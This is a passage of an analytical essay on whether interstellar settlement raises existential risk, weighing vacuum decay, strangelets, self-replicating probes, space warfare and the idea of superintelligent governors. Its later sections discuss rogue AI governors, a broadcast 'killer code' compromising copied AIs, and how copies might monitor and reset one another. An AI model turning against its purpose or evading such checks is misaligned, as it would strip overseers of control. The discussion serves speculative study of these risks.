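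Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is an economic model published by Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2020. In the model, as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Under some conditions this reduces the risk exponentially, which is fast enough for its sum to stay finite. Thorstad objects that the dangers people fear most, such as hostile AI and engineered diseases, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, equipment that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

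Thorstad does not expect space settlement to bring safety soon. It protects mainly against natural disasters, and Ord estimates the existential risk from those at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad grants that distance might protect settlements around many stars, but not until many millennia from now.

His later paper, *High risk, low reward*, also considers a civilisation that expands in every direction, so each century's value grows as the cube of time. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and about 75 million times if it's 0.2 per cent. But Thorstad holds the risk constant while the settlements multiply. If the risk grew with the number of settlements, as the shared risk does in Ord's model, most of that extra value would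 disappear.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall replies to Thorstad that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but he doubts that all would. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and want nothing more to do with it. He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, probably because they hardly interact. A hostile AI could spread by radio only if somebody received the message, so a settlement that refused to listen might escape. Others might give up modern technology altogether. If there were enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived.

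The arithmetic supports Rendall's argument if each settlement has some independent chance of surviving. If 1,000 isolated settlements each had a 1 per cent chance, about ten would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be less than one in 20,000. One commenter doubted that isolation would help much against AI, since a system able to wipe out humanity on Earth could send killer probes to places that ignored its messages. Rendall thought few attackers would bother to seek out isolated settlements and that defenders would probably see an attack coming.

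Another commenter, apparently Stone, argued that isolation would be no defence if any colony invented something able to destroy the galaxy. Rendall's post had already allowed that vacuum decay might be an exception to his argument. Isolation makes settlements more independent, so they are less likely to die of the same contagious idea. But it also makes civilisation more vulnerable to disasters that settlements can't keep out. If one of Rendall's hermit settlements triggered vacuum decay, it would kill everyone else too, and its neighbours might know nothing about its experiments until it was too late.

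Neither Thorstad nor Rendall settles whether a governor could keep many settlements safe. Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single manager, and Rendall considers superintelligences mainly as guards for individual settlements.

### How much safety a governor would have to supply

In the LessWrong version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone describes the government that must travel with the first settlers as "seemingly superintelligent". The accumulation formula gives only how low the risk in each system must be. Any combination of physics, law and machinery that achieves that level would be enough, so the formula alone doesn't show that superintelligence is needed.

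For 100 million systems to have only a 1 per cent combined chance of disaster over a million years, each system's risk must be about one in 100 trillion per century. If it would otherwise be one in a billion, 99.999 per cent of the disasters have to be prevented. Either a governing superintelligence or a resource cap that prevents 99.9 per cent of them and a monitor that catches 99 per cent of the rest might achieve this. If the risk were already below one in 100 trillion because the hazards are so hard to cause, the settlers could leave without a governor.

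But if the risk would otherwise be one in 10,000 per system, safeguards would have to prevent all but one in 10 billion disasters. It's hard to think of a human institution that reliable, so Stone's case for a superintelligence would be much stronger, provided a superintelligence could do better. How reliable safeguards must be therefore depends mainly on how easy it is to destroy a galaxy.

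## Whether anything could destroy a whole galactic civilisation

Vacuum decay fits the definition of a galactic existential risk better than any other hazard because no known shield could stop it. It also has a basis in ordinary particle physics, which describes the world as a set of fields that fill all of space. Particles are ripples in these fields, and the vacuum is the state without ripples, which should be the state of lowest energy.

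One of these fields, the Higgs field, gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if pushed up the slope and released. Since the 1970s physicists have speculated that a deeper valley lies beyond the hill, where the Higgs field would be much stronger. If so, our vacuum is metastable, meaning it lasts only until something gets the field past the hill.

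Quantum mechanics lets the field tunnel through the energy barrier even when it lacks the energy to go over it. Silver, in *An Empty Threat*, says this is unlikely to happen for far longer than the universe has existed. The worry is that a settler might cause the field to cross the barrier sooner.

The change would begin in a tiny bubble. *Destroying the universe* compares it to a bubble of gas in a fizzy drink, which releases energy in proportion to its volume but must spend energy to create its surface. If the new vacuum releases energy *ε* per unit of volume and the bubble's wall costs *σ* per unit of area, a bubble of radius *R* has energy

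*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*.

With *σ* and *ε* both set to 1, forming a bubble of radius 1 takes 8.4 units of energy, and forming one of radius 2 takes 16.8. At radius 3 the net energy needed is zero, and at radius 4 the bubble has released 67 units. The energy needed peaks at the critical size, *R* = 2*σ*/*ε*. A smaller bubble shrinks until it vanishes because shrinking lowers its energy, while a larger one keeps growing because growth lowers its energy.

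The wall of a growing bubble of vacuum decay would arrive at almost the same time as the radiation that could reveal it. In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed that the space inside would probably collapse, so even an unfamiliar form of life could not replace what the bubble destroyed.

### What it would take to start vacuum decay

The Standard Model, the best-tested theory of particles, predicts a deeper valley for the Higgs field when extrapolated to energies far beyond any experiment. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) puts the top of the hill between the two valleys at a field strength of about 10 billion GeV, where one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. A collision in the Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000 GeV.

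Strumia calculates that about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, could trigger the decay. According to *Destroying the universe*, the total energy required would be less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift a 10-kilogram suitcase to a third-floor window. If that's right, limiting how much energy settlements may own would do little by itself to prevent the decay, though the equipment might be too large to hide.

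The main difficulty is making the bosons converge on one point from every direction at once, as a single spherical wave. A Higgs boson decays almost immediately, so the builders would have to make each one on the spot, perhaps by colliding muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The accelerator would be about 25 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Moon. A spacefaring civilisation might be able to build one, but each collision would produce a boson flying in one direction instead of a piece of the wave, and debris from failed collisions would spoil the pattern. Avoiding this would require the muons themselves to arrive as a matching wave, which the essay describes as fantastical.

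Using more energetic collisions doesn't solve the problem of triggering vacuum decay. Strumia found that a collision between a few particles hardly ever produces the many Higgs bosons needed together, and that a hot fireball is extremely unlikely to trigger decay at any temperature.

Some physicists think a tiny black hole could start a bubble, much as a scratch on a glass does in a fizzy drink. Others calculate that decay would remain extremely unlikely even then, and *Destroying the universe* gives their view an 80 per cent chance of being right. With existing methods, making the black hole by colliding two muons would also require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

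The essay estimates a 70 per cent chance that the deeper Higgs valley exists. If the valley exists, the essay puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could create the wave at 10 per cent. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that black holes would work and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that somebody could make suitable ones, for a combined 6 per cent. Together, these estimates give roughly a 10 per cent chance that someone could destroy the universe through the Higgs field.

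There may also be deeper vacuums unrelated to the Higgs field. String theory, the best-known attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, predicts a vast number of vacuums, nearly all of them metastable. The essay gives an 80 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance that somebody could trigger its decay, or 16 per cent overall. Combining both sources of instability, it estimates about a 90 per cent chance that our vacuum is false and about a 25 per cent chance that somebody could deliberately trigger its decay.

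More than half of that 25 per cent therefore comes from physics nobody understands. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that particles colliding at the Planck energy, about a billion times the height of the Higgs hill, could do it. *Destroying the universe* doubts that even this would be enough, and presents its 16 per cent estimate as a guess.

### What physicists told the survey

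In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues report what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They identified 105 researchers with relevant expertise, and 20 replied. Seventeen of the 20 had published on vacuum decay, and half were professors.

The survey's respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent on average, but they fell into three camps. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, mostly because they expect undiscovered physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six gave exactly 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know.

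Survey respondents then estimated the chance that, if the vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. Eleven answered zero, five answered between 90 and 100 per cent, one answered 50 per cent and another 10. The paper's average of 18.8 per cent looks like a mistake, because the seven answers above zero add up to at least 510, which makes the average of 20 answers at least 25.5 per cent. Either way, an average is a poor summary of these answers, since most were near one end of the scale or the other.

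Four of those who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have happened already. Cosmic rays partly support this argument. The most energetic one ever detected would hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the effective energy of an LHC collision, and many such collisions have happened in Earth's history. This is good evidence that the next few colliders will be safe. But no natural process has ever brought a large number of particles together at such energies in the pattern Strumia describes. The heat of the early universe doesn't settle the question either, because by Strumia's calculation heat is a very poor trigger.

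The five who gave high answers argued that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this persuasive and, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gave vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment that the survey's figure of about 50 per cent was for the vacuum being metastable, and that its figure for triggering decay was much lower. Stone replied that the 50 per cent was a personal estimate, which assumed that somebody could certainly trigger decay if the vacuum was metastable.

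Finnveden answered that physicists can predict how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. This seems right, since a state can be consistent with the laws of physics and still be impossible to reach from the present one. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives about a 9 per cent chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, or at least 12 per cent with the corrected average, rather than Stone's 50 per cent.

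These numbers come from a small and possibly unusual group. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared that journalists would use the results to attack particle colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents, probably unconsciously, to give low answers. The word "reliably" may also have lowered the answers, because it excludes a method that fails 999 times in 1,000, even though a settlement could keep trying it.

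### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons are made of the two lightest kinds of quark. Under enough pressure they might dissolve into strange matter, which also contains a third kind, the strange quark. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a droplet of it, called a strangelet, might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. A converted Earth would be a ball roughly 300 metres across. Stone suggests that colliding neutron stars or very advanced technology might make strangelets, and that each converted world would scatter more of them.

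The droplets would spread out with distance, but one would be enough. An Earth-sized planet at the distance of Proxima Centauri would catch about one in every 160 billion billion droplets thrown out evenly in all directions from here. If each droplet were as heavy as a million protons, 160 billion billion of them would weigh only about a quarter of a kilogram.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt the danger. Neutron stars have probably collided thousands of times in the Milky Way, and each collision throws out far more matter than Earth contains. If a few thousand tonnes of that matter had been contagious strangelets, they would have hit planets thousands of light-years away, yet astronomers see ordinary stars wherever they look. Earth's survival would be poor evidence, since nobody would be here to notice if Earth had been converted, but people on Earth could see conversions elsewhere.

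So natural strangelets probably don't exist, or don't spread. One possible reason they don't spread is that they would repel atomic nuclei, since most calculations give them a positive electric charge. A settlement might deliberately make a more dangerous kind, but its neighbours would have a chance to respond, because strangelets travel more slowly than light and convert only what they touch. Stone thinks an advanced civilisation could probably solve the problem, and suggests in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* equipping each star system to detect strange matter and repel it with particle beams or gravitational waves.

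### Self-replicating probes

Self-replicating weapons seem physically possible. In 2025 Stone put the chance that such machines are possible at 100 per cent, and the chance that they would end a galactic civilisation at 75 per cent. Finnveden thought 75 per cent was too high. Stross's griefers kill young civilisations that have no defences, but a civilisation that already occupied the galaxy could look for weapons under construction and destroy them.

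How hard it is to stop a self-replicating probe depends on where it lands. Suppose it reaches an empty star system and the number of machines doubles every 10 years. The nearest settlers, 10 light-years away, can detect the machines once there are about 1,000, which takes a century. By the time the light reaches them, there are 2,000. If the settlers send a fleet immediately, it will face about 8,000 machines if it travels at half the speed of light, or 2 million if it travels at a tenth. People already living in the system could attack within days of noticing anything.

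This fits Stone's later view that such probes may be easy to defend against unless somebody releases them into uninhabited space and lets them grow. The danger would then be greatest while much of the galaxy was still empty. Each new settlement would add to the accumulating risk that somebody releases such probes, but it could also help defend against them.

In 2025 Stone couldn't imagine a defence against a probe that studied its enemies' defences and redesigned itself to beat them. But the defenders could redesign their weapons too, using the industry of a whole star system. Fighting such a probe would be a war, so the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders usually win wars in space.

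### Attack and defence across light-years

Stone argued in 2025 that offence always wins in the end because there is always a more powerful weapon, but admitted that this was a minority view. Finnveden thought defence more likely to have the advantage, though he wasn't very confident. To destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small spot. The defender can make the target harder to hit by moving it unpredictably.

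Distance helps protect a target that moves unpredictably. Suppose a space habitat 10 kilometres across randomly changes its speed by a metre per second, about walking pace. An attacker as far away as the Moon sees it 1.3 seconds late and needs another 1.3 seconds to hit it with a laser, so the habitat has moved less than 3 metres from its expected position. At 10 light-years the total delay is 20 years, and the habitat could be anywhere within about 630,000 kilometres of its expected position. The attacker would have to cover an area about 16 billion times as large as the target.

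Planets and stars can't dodge like this. People who wanted the full advantage of distance would have to live in moving habitats, and large structures around stars would remain easy targets.

Sandberg draws a similar conclusion in *Anders Sandberg on war in space*. He thinks war is unlikely at some distances and likelier at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moves fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives its target time to move. He expects the largest distances to strongly favour defenders, but he's less sure about the distances between stars, partly because that depends on how well people learn to travel.

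Whether attackers have the advantage is disputed even in Earth orbit. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that states wrongly believe they do, and that this belief is pushing states into a self-defeating arms race.

Wiblin, in *war in space*, presents a much more detailed analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side controls a whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology under the known laws of physics. Millidge considers three weapons:

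- **Lasers** arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim at where things were 5 million years earlier. They would devastate anything on a predictable orbit and mostly miss habitats that kept moving.
- **Projectiles** at nine-tenths of the speed of light can steer towards moving targets. However, they arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender only has to push them off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, given a light-year away, makes a projectile miss by about 35,000 kilometres.
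- **Invasion ships** have to slow down before they arrive. Their engines would point at the defenders and reveal them, and the invaders would then face an enemy with a galaxy's worth of industry.

Millidge concludes that a galaxy that has prepared for war would need far fewer resources to defend itself than an attacker would need, though a surprise attack could cripple one that hasn't prepared. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises nine objections to the physics but accepts that the conclusion may still hold. The most serious objection is that the analysis greatly underestimates how large the lasers would have to be, and correcting this helps the defenders. To focus infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres wide in another galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, a laser would need an aperture about 80 million kilometres across, more than half the distance from Earth to the Sun.

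At a range of 10 light-years, though, an aperture of about 320 kilometres would have the same effect. The shorter range is relevant because Stone's settlers live in one galaxy. Millidge himself thinks attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for defenders. The analysis also assumes that nobody will discover new physics, which is a strong assumption over millions of years.

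By 2026 Stone thought that physics favours the defender, but that the size of the advantage matters and is hard to determine. If attack took ten times the resources of defence, a settlement would be safe from any one neighbour of similar size but not from an alliance of twenty. A large advantage would also make war less tempting, since nobody would need to strike first out of fear. Torres has argued that space colonies would live in such fear of one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

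Even a large advantage for defenders wouldn't help against vacuum decay, which requires no aim and could start in the attacker's own laboratory.

### Whether settlers could outrun a disaster

Some settlers might try to outrun a disaster they couldn't stop, but they would remain within one another's reach however fast they flew apart. In relativity, speeds *u* and *v* combine to give (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light, and the result is always less than *c* if *u* and *v* are both less than *c*.

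A head start only delays a fleet's destruction by a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. If the fleet travels at a fraction *f* of the speed of light and the disaster starts from the same place *h* years later, the disaster catches it *h*/(1 − *f*) years after departure. With a 1,000-year head start, a fleet lasts 10,000 years at 0.9 times the speed of light and a million years at 0.999 times.

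Only the expansion of the universe can make the escape permanent. The space between distant galaxies is growing, and eventually it will grow too fast for light to cross. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* quoted an AI model's estimate that two probes leaving in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light would lose contact for good after about 20 billion years. That may be too high, since a rough calculation gives less than 10 billion, but either is a very long time to avoid a disaster. Another commenter noted that, until then, the survivors of a disaster would be a thin shell of settlements fleeing outwards from the destruction. They couldn't stop often to build new ships.

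An appendix to *Destroying the universe* calculates how much would survive if people settled one galaxy after another and some galaxies triggered vacuum decay. The settlers at the frontier can escape if they advance at more than *e*^(−*τ*/*T*) times the speed of light, where *τ* is the time between settling a galaxy and triggering decay there, and *T* (roughly 14 billion years) is the time in which the expansion of the universe multiplies distances by about 2.7. They have to exceed 99.99 per cent of the speed of light if *τ* is a million years, but 99.3 per cent is enough if it is 100 million years.

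Above that speed, some of the outermost galaxies survive even if many others trigger decay, but at lower speeds almost nothing does. Speed would not save those who stayed behind in the Milky Way.

Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem" because the expansion of the universe would keep it from reaching everything. But a bubble that started today could destroy everything within about 16 billion light-years. Stone thinks moving settlements apart until the expansion separates them might work on a small scale. The fuel would use up resources that people could otherwise spend on living well.

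### Adding up the known hazards

Stone's 2025 essay estimates the chance that each hazard on its list is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column below shows the product of the two estimates.

| Hazard | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
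| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Collapse of society or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the hazards are independent, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one is real and deadly, which agrees with Stone's view that this is extremely likely. But several entries don't belong in an argument about settlement. Finnveden notes that a society's collapse need not spread to everyone else. A collision with another universe could happen whether or not anyone left Earth. The three largest entries depend heavily on attackers winning wars.

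Without those five entries the total falls to 68 per cent, and to 42 per cent if vacuum decay is also given about 10 per cent, roughly what the survey implies. Most of the remaining entries are speculative physics, for which Stone admits that a conservative estimate would be nearer 1 per cent than 10. A commenter on Stone's essay adds that most modern theories of time travel allow only self-consistent histories, so nobody could use it to undo a civilisation's past. With the speculative entries at 1 per cent, the total is about 13 per cent, mostly from vacuum decay.

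That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that defenders always win. Even so, it is very high for a hazard that could kill everyone in a galaxy. Physicists may be able to refine the estimate fairly soon, since much of the uncertainty about the Higgs valley comes from not knowing the top quark's mass precisely enough. *Destroying the universe* predicts better measurements after data from the upgraded Large Hadron Collider begin to appear in the early 2030s.

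### Hazards nobody has thought of

Adding up the known hazards leaves out the undiscovered ones, which Stone thinks are more numerous. Stone's evidence is a count of threats to Earth by decade of discovery, which depends on how hard people look. An earlier list, which Stone published in 2023, had only 19 threats. Recent decades may also look quiet because scientists sometimes discover an object or process long before anyone realises it could be dangerous. Stone remarks that a graph of these counts would have looked much more alarming in 1980, so its shape is a poor guide to what will come next.

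Astronomers find many of the threats to Earth by observing the sky. A new way to destroy a galaxy would more likely come from fundamental physics or engineering, and telescopes might never reveal it. The count of discoveries also includes proposed dangers that may not be real. Physicists have discussed vacuum decay for about fifty years without settling whether it is a real danger.

To destroy a whole galactic civilisation, an unknown hazard would have to cross the space between stars without fading away, and overcome or bypass every defence on the way. It would also have to be something that nature hasn't already set off many times in the Milky Way's history of more than 10 billion years. These conditions exclude many accidents, but not things that only a designer would assemble, such as the wave of Higgs bosons.

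Some hazards therefore probably remain undiscovered, but nobody can say how many or how likely they are to be real. Future physics might also reveal new defences, but they would protect settlers from a new hazard only if somebody built them before anyone set it off.

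## Whether a superintelligence could govern across light-years

An interstellar government would always be acting on old information. If the nearest enforcer is 50 light-years from a settlement, an alarm takes 50 years to reach it, and its ships take at least another 50 to arrive. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would arrive 150 years after the alarm was sent, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive after 550 years.

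Warnings travel faster than ships but still take about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Suppose a governor at the galaxy's centre discovers that a common industrial process can trigger vacuum decay, and broadcasts a warning. If the settled stars are spread evenly over the galaxy's disc, the warning will take about 33,000 years on average to reach them. If there are 100 million settled systems, and the inhabitants of each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of discovering the process independently, those of about 33 systems will discover it before the warning arrives and will have to recognise the danger without help.

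Faster-than-light signals would solve this problem. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone mentions wormholes and "quantum coupling" as possible ways round the delay. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a similar idea, that advanced aliens might communicate through quantum entanglement. In standard quantum mechanics, entanglement can't carry a message. Measurements on two entangled particles give matching results however far apart the particles are, but neither experimenter can choose which result to get. Similarly, two people whose coins always landed the same way up would share a random sequence, but neither could use it to tell the other anything.

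Wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant places, are less clearly ruled out, though nobody has found one or knows how to hold one open. They might also make time travel possible, which is on Stone's list of galactic hazards. A superintelligence that governed through wormholes would therefore depend on one of the technologies it most needed to keep from everyone else.

Without such signals, no central ruler could decide what happens at distant stars. Stone proposes separate but coordinated superintelligences instead. Each would need its own sensors, enough force to stop the local settlers, and the authority to use that force without asking anyone. A distant capital could still write the laws, but the local superintelligence would have to interpret them. The network would be a singleton, in Bostrom's sense of a single decision-making agency, only if all its members kept acting on the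 same goals.

At the largest distances, copies of a superintelligence couldn't stay in touch. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg points out that the expansion of the universe would eventually prevent one part of a civilisation from telling another that a war had begun. A copy beyond that limit would have to manage forever with whatever it knew when contact ended.

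### How copies might keep the same goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the best-known case that machines could keep their goals for so long, in *AGI and Lock-In*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, so it need not be superintelligent. They argue that AGI would make it technologically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. They also argue that institutions made of such machines could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

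The easiest part is storing the specification of the governor's goals. A digital record is a string of ones and zeros, so a machine can check whether a copy is exact. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping every year. The governor keeps 19 copies of its goals, compares them annually, and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. An error survives only if at least ten copies of the same bit flip in the same year. If the goals take up a quadrillion bits, or about 125 terabytes, the chance that even one bit is wrong after a million years is below one in 10,000. With 25 copies, the chance is even smaller after a trillion years.

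These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A governor could make that more likely by keeping them on different planets and in different kinds of memory. It would also have to replace worn-out hardware, but this needn't change the data.

An exact text doesn't guarantee a constant meaning, though. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that separate railway carriages for black and white passengers were compatible with the Constitution's promise of equal protection. In 1954 it ruled that separate schools weren't. Nobody had changed a word of the promise, but different judges were reading it. To avoid this, the governor's makers could store a complete digital mind that already understood the goals. The governor could then wake that mind and ask what the goals meant, which human institutions can't do with their founders.

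The copies could also check one another's behaviour. Each year, several in each star system might receive the same difficult cases, such as a dispute over a new kind of engine. If one answered differently from the rest, the others would suspend it, look for a fault and restart it from the stored original. Together, these steps would remove several causes of political change, including the death of leaders and the gradual shift in opinions from one generation to the next.

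Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a lasting institution is feasible, which is weaker than predicting that one will exist. The most durable institution they describe would have the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers and be strong enough to defend itself, but something outside it could still destroy it. Their argument also depends on people being able to build machines that pursue the chosen values, because error correction would preserve a mistaken goal just as reliably as a good one.

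The historical record suggests how much such an institution would have to improve on human ones. Sandberg fitted curves to the lifespans of past civilisations and found that their risk of collapse stayed roughly constant as they grew older. He concluded that they probably fell through bad luck rather than ageing. If a government had an even chance of surviving any 300-year period, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about one in 10¹⁰⁰. If he is right, improving those odds would require the governor to survive wars, plagues and blunders as well as prevent decay.

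Writers who take lock-in seriously differ in how sure they are of it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions and widespread space settlement as events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's wider argument and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The claim about competent behaviour over millions of years is much less secure than the claim about storage, which seems secure because it rests on well-understood mathematics. Digital computers are less than a century old, and nobody has watched a machine pursue a complicated goal for even a decade.

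### Fixed goals and new hazards

A governor with fixed goals could still change its beliefs. Doctors changed their minds about bloodletting but kept the aim of healing patients, and a governor could likewise learn new physics while keeping the aim of preventing disasters. Stone suggests that a central authority could send new knowledge to all the copies "like a software update expanding at the speed of light". But Stone recognises a trade-off between ensuring that no known disaster can ever happen and staying adaptable as knowledge changes.

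New knowledge can change what a goal requires, so two governors with the same goal can end up enforcing different rules. Imagine two identical governors, 10,000 light-years apart, with orders to prevent astronomical suffering. One discovers a planet covered in simple organisms that recoil from damage. After long study, it decides that they feel pain and bans the industries that harm them. The other has studied only digital minds and develops a theory on which such organisms feel nothing, so it permits the same industries under the same orders.

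Restoring both governors from the original backup would end the disagreement, but they would lose everything they had learned since. If the restored governors read the records of what had happened after the backup, they might repeat the same reasoning and disagree again. If they didn't read the records, they wouldn't know about any hazard that scientists had discovered in that time.

Comparing copies' answers alone cannot distinguish a malfunction from a discovery, because the first governor to discover a real hazard will disagree with all the others, as a broken one would. If the others restore any copy that disagrees with the majority, they will erase the discovery. They could examine the dissenting copy's evidence instead, but a clever malfunctioning governor could offer persuasive evidence too. They would be safer repeating the observations themselves, if doing so were harmless.

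When distant governors can each issue updates, systems need a way to decide which update counts. Suppose two governors 60,000 light-years apart send out conflicting rules at about the same time. Systems receive the nearer governor's rule first. If every system follows the first rule it receives, the galaxy splits into two legal regions. A fixed order of precedence would reunite them, but some systems would have to abandon a rule they had enforced for up to 60,000 years.

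The makers could let updates add prohibitions but never remove them. A forged update then couldn't legalise a weapon, but it could stop a settlement from using something it needed, such as its power stations. Honest mistakes would also accumulate. If one unnecessary prohibition were added every thousand years, there would be a thousand after a million years.

Sandberg's deeper objection to fixing goals early is that more important kinds of value may remain undiscovered. He suggests that value may have emerged in stages, with pleasure and pain appearing long before any sense of justice. On that view, people today may know as little about what matters as primordial slime knew about awareness. Sandberg calls systems that force everyone to do the same thing "terrifyingly dangerous", though he thinks a singleton might be worth having if it kept humanity from destroying itself.

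Giving the governor as few permanent goals as possible would help. A governor whose only permanent goal was to prevent vacuum decay would have far less to reinterpret than one that also had to prevent suffering, and it could leave moral discoveries to the settlers. But it would still have to decide which new experiments were too dangerous, and copies with different evidence would sometimes disagree.

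### When some of the copies fail

If every star has its own governor, many small risks again add up, this time among the governors. If each of 100 million governors has an independent one-in-a-billion chance per century of turning against its purpose, one will do so every thousand years on average, or a million in a billion years. To keep the total chance of a galactic disaster over that time to 1 per cent, each rogue governor must have no more than a one-in-100-million chance of causing one before the others stop it.

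Other governors in the same star system would have to do nearly everything needed to stop a rogue governor. If the nearest neighbours were 10 light-years away, they would take at least 20 years to see what it was doing and reach it, and it would control the local police force during that time.

Identical governors are more likely to fail together, and a message sent to every star could endanger them all. Naudé describes a "killer code" that a hostile alien intelligence might broadcast, which would run the aliens' programs on the computers of any civilisation that downloaded it. A code that worked on one governor would probably work on every exact copy, and the network's own update system could spread it from star to star.

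The makers could protect the update system by having each governor accept only short, cryptographically signed messages in a strict format. Limiting messages to rules such as "forbid collisions above this energy" would leave little room for an attack. It would also prevent the makers from sending a new theory of physics, so the governors would be harder to manipulate but less able to understand why a rule existed or how to apply it to an unfamiliar situation.

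### What even a superintelligence couldn't foresee

A superintelligence can draw more conclusions from the evidence than people can, but sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose two theories predict the same results for every past experiment and differ only on a new one. The first predicts that the new experiment will be harmless, and the second predicts that it will trigger vacuum decay. Performing it would show which theory is wrong, but if the second is true, nobody will survive to record the result. More thought might show that one theory is simpler or more elegant, but that wouldn't prove it true.

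Safe measurements can sometimes answer a question that would be dangerous to test directly. For example, measurements of the top quark's mass may show whether the Higgs field has a deeper valley. However, the top of the hill before that valley lies at a field strength about 700,000 times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, and the calculation assumes that no undiscovered particle affects the result anywhere in that range. A superintelligence could calculate correctly and still be wrong about that assumption.

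The governor would then have to choose between forbidding the experiment and accepting some risk. If it forbade everything it couldn't prove safe, it would block a lot of harmless science, possibly including the research that would have revealed a defence. If it allowed experiments with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the total risk would reach 1 per cent after about 10 million of them. A galaxy of 100 million settled systems would reach that number if one system in ten ran a single experiment.

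A superintelligence also could not check every possible message for the contagious idea Stone fears. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A general proof might avoid the need to check each message, but mathematics limits what such proofs can do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Similar results cover most other questions about what programs eventually do. These results still allow proofs about particular programs, so the governor's makers could perhaps build some of its parts so simply that they were provably immune to dangerous messages. They couldn't do the same for human settlers, whose minds are complex and not open to redesign without their consent.

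A rival of equal intelligence could also make itself unpredictable by choosing at random. Suppose the rival can hide a weapon at any of 100 sites, and the governor can inspect ten of them each year. If the rival picks a site at random, the governor has a 10 per cent chance of finding the weapon that year, however intelligent it is. If the rival moves the weapon to a new random site every year, the governor has an 88 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 20 years. The governor would therefore probably detect a slow project, but to detect a fast one reliably it would need to inspect more sites each year, which takes more instruments rather than more intelligence.

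In this example the governor knows what to look for. If the rival has invented a weapon the governor can't recognise, inspecting all 100 sites might not help. The governor's best protection is therefore to stop rivals from becoming its equal, for example by limiting the size of computers.

### Coordination without messages

Some commenters on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* hoped that distant minds could coordinate without waiting for messages, through what is known as acausal trade. Each party works out what the other wants and how it reasons, then does its share of a bargain because it predicts that the other will reason the same way and do its share too. Neither sends a message or learns in time whether the other kept its side.

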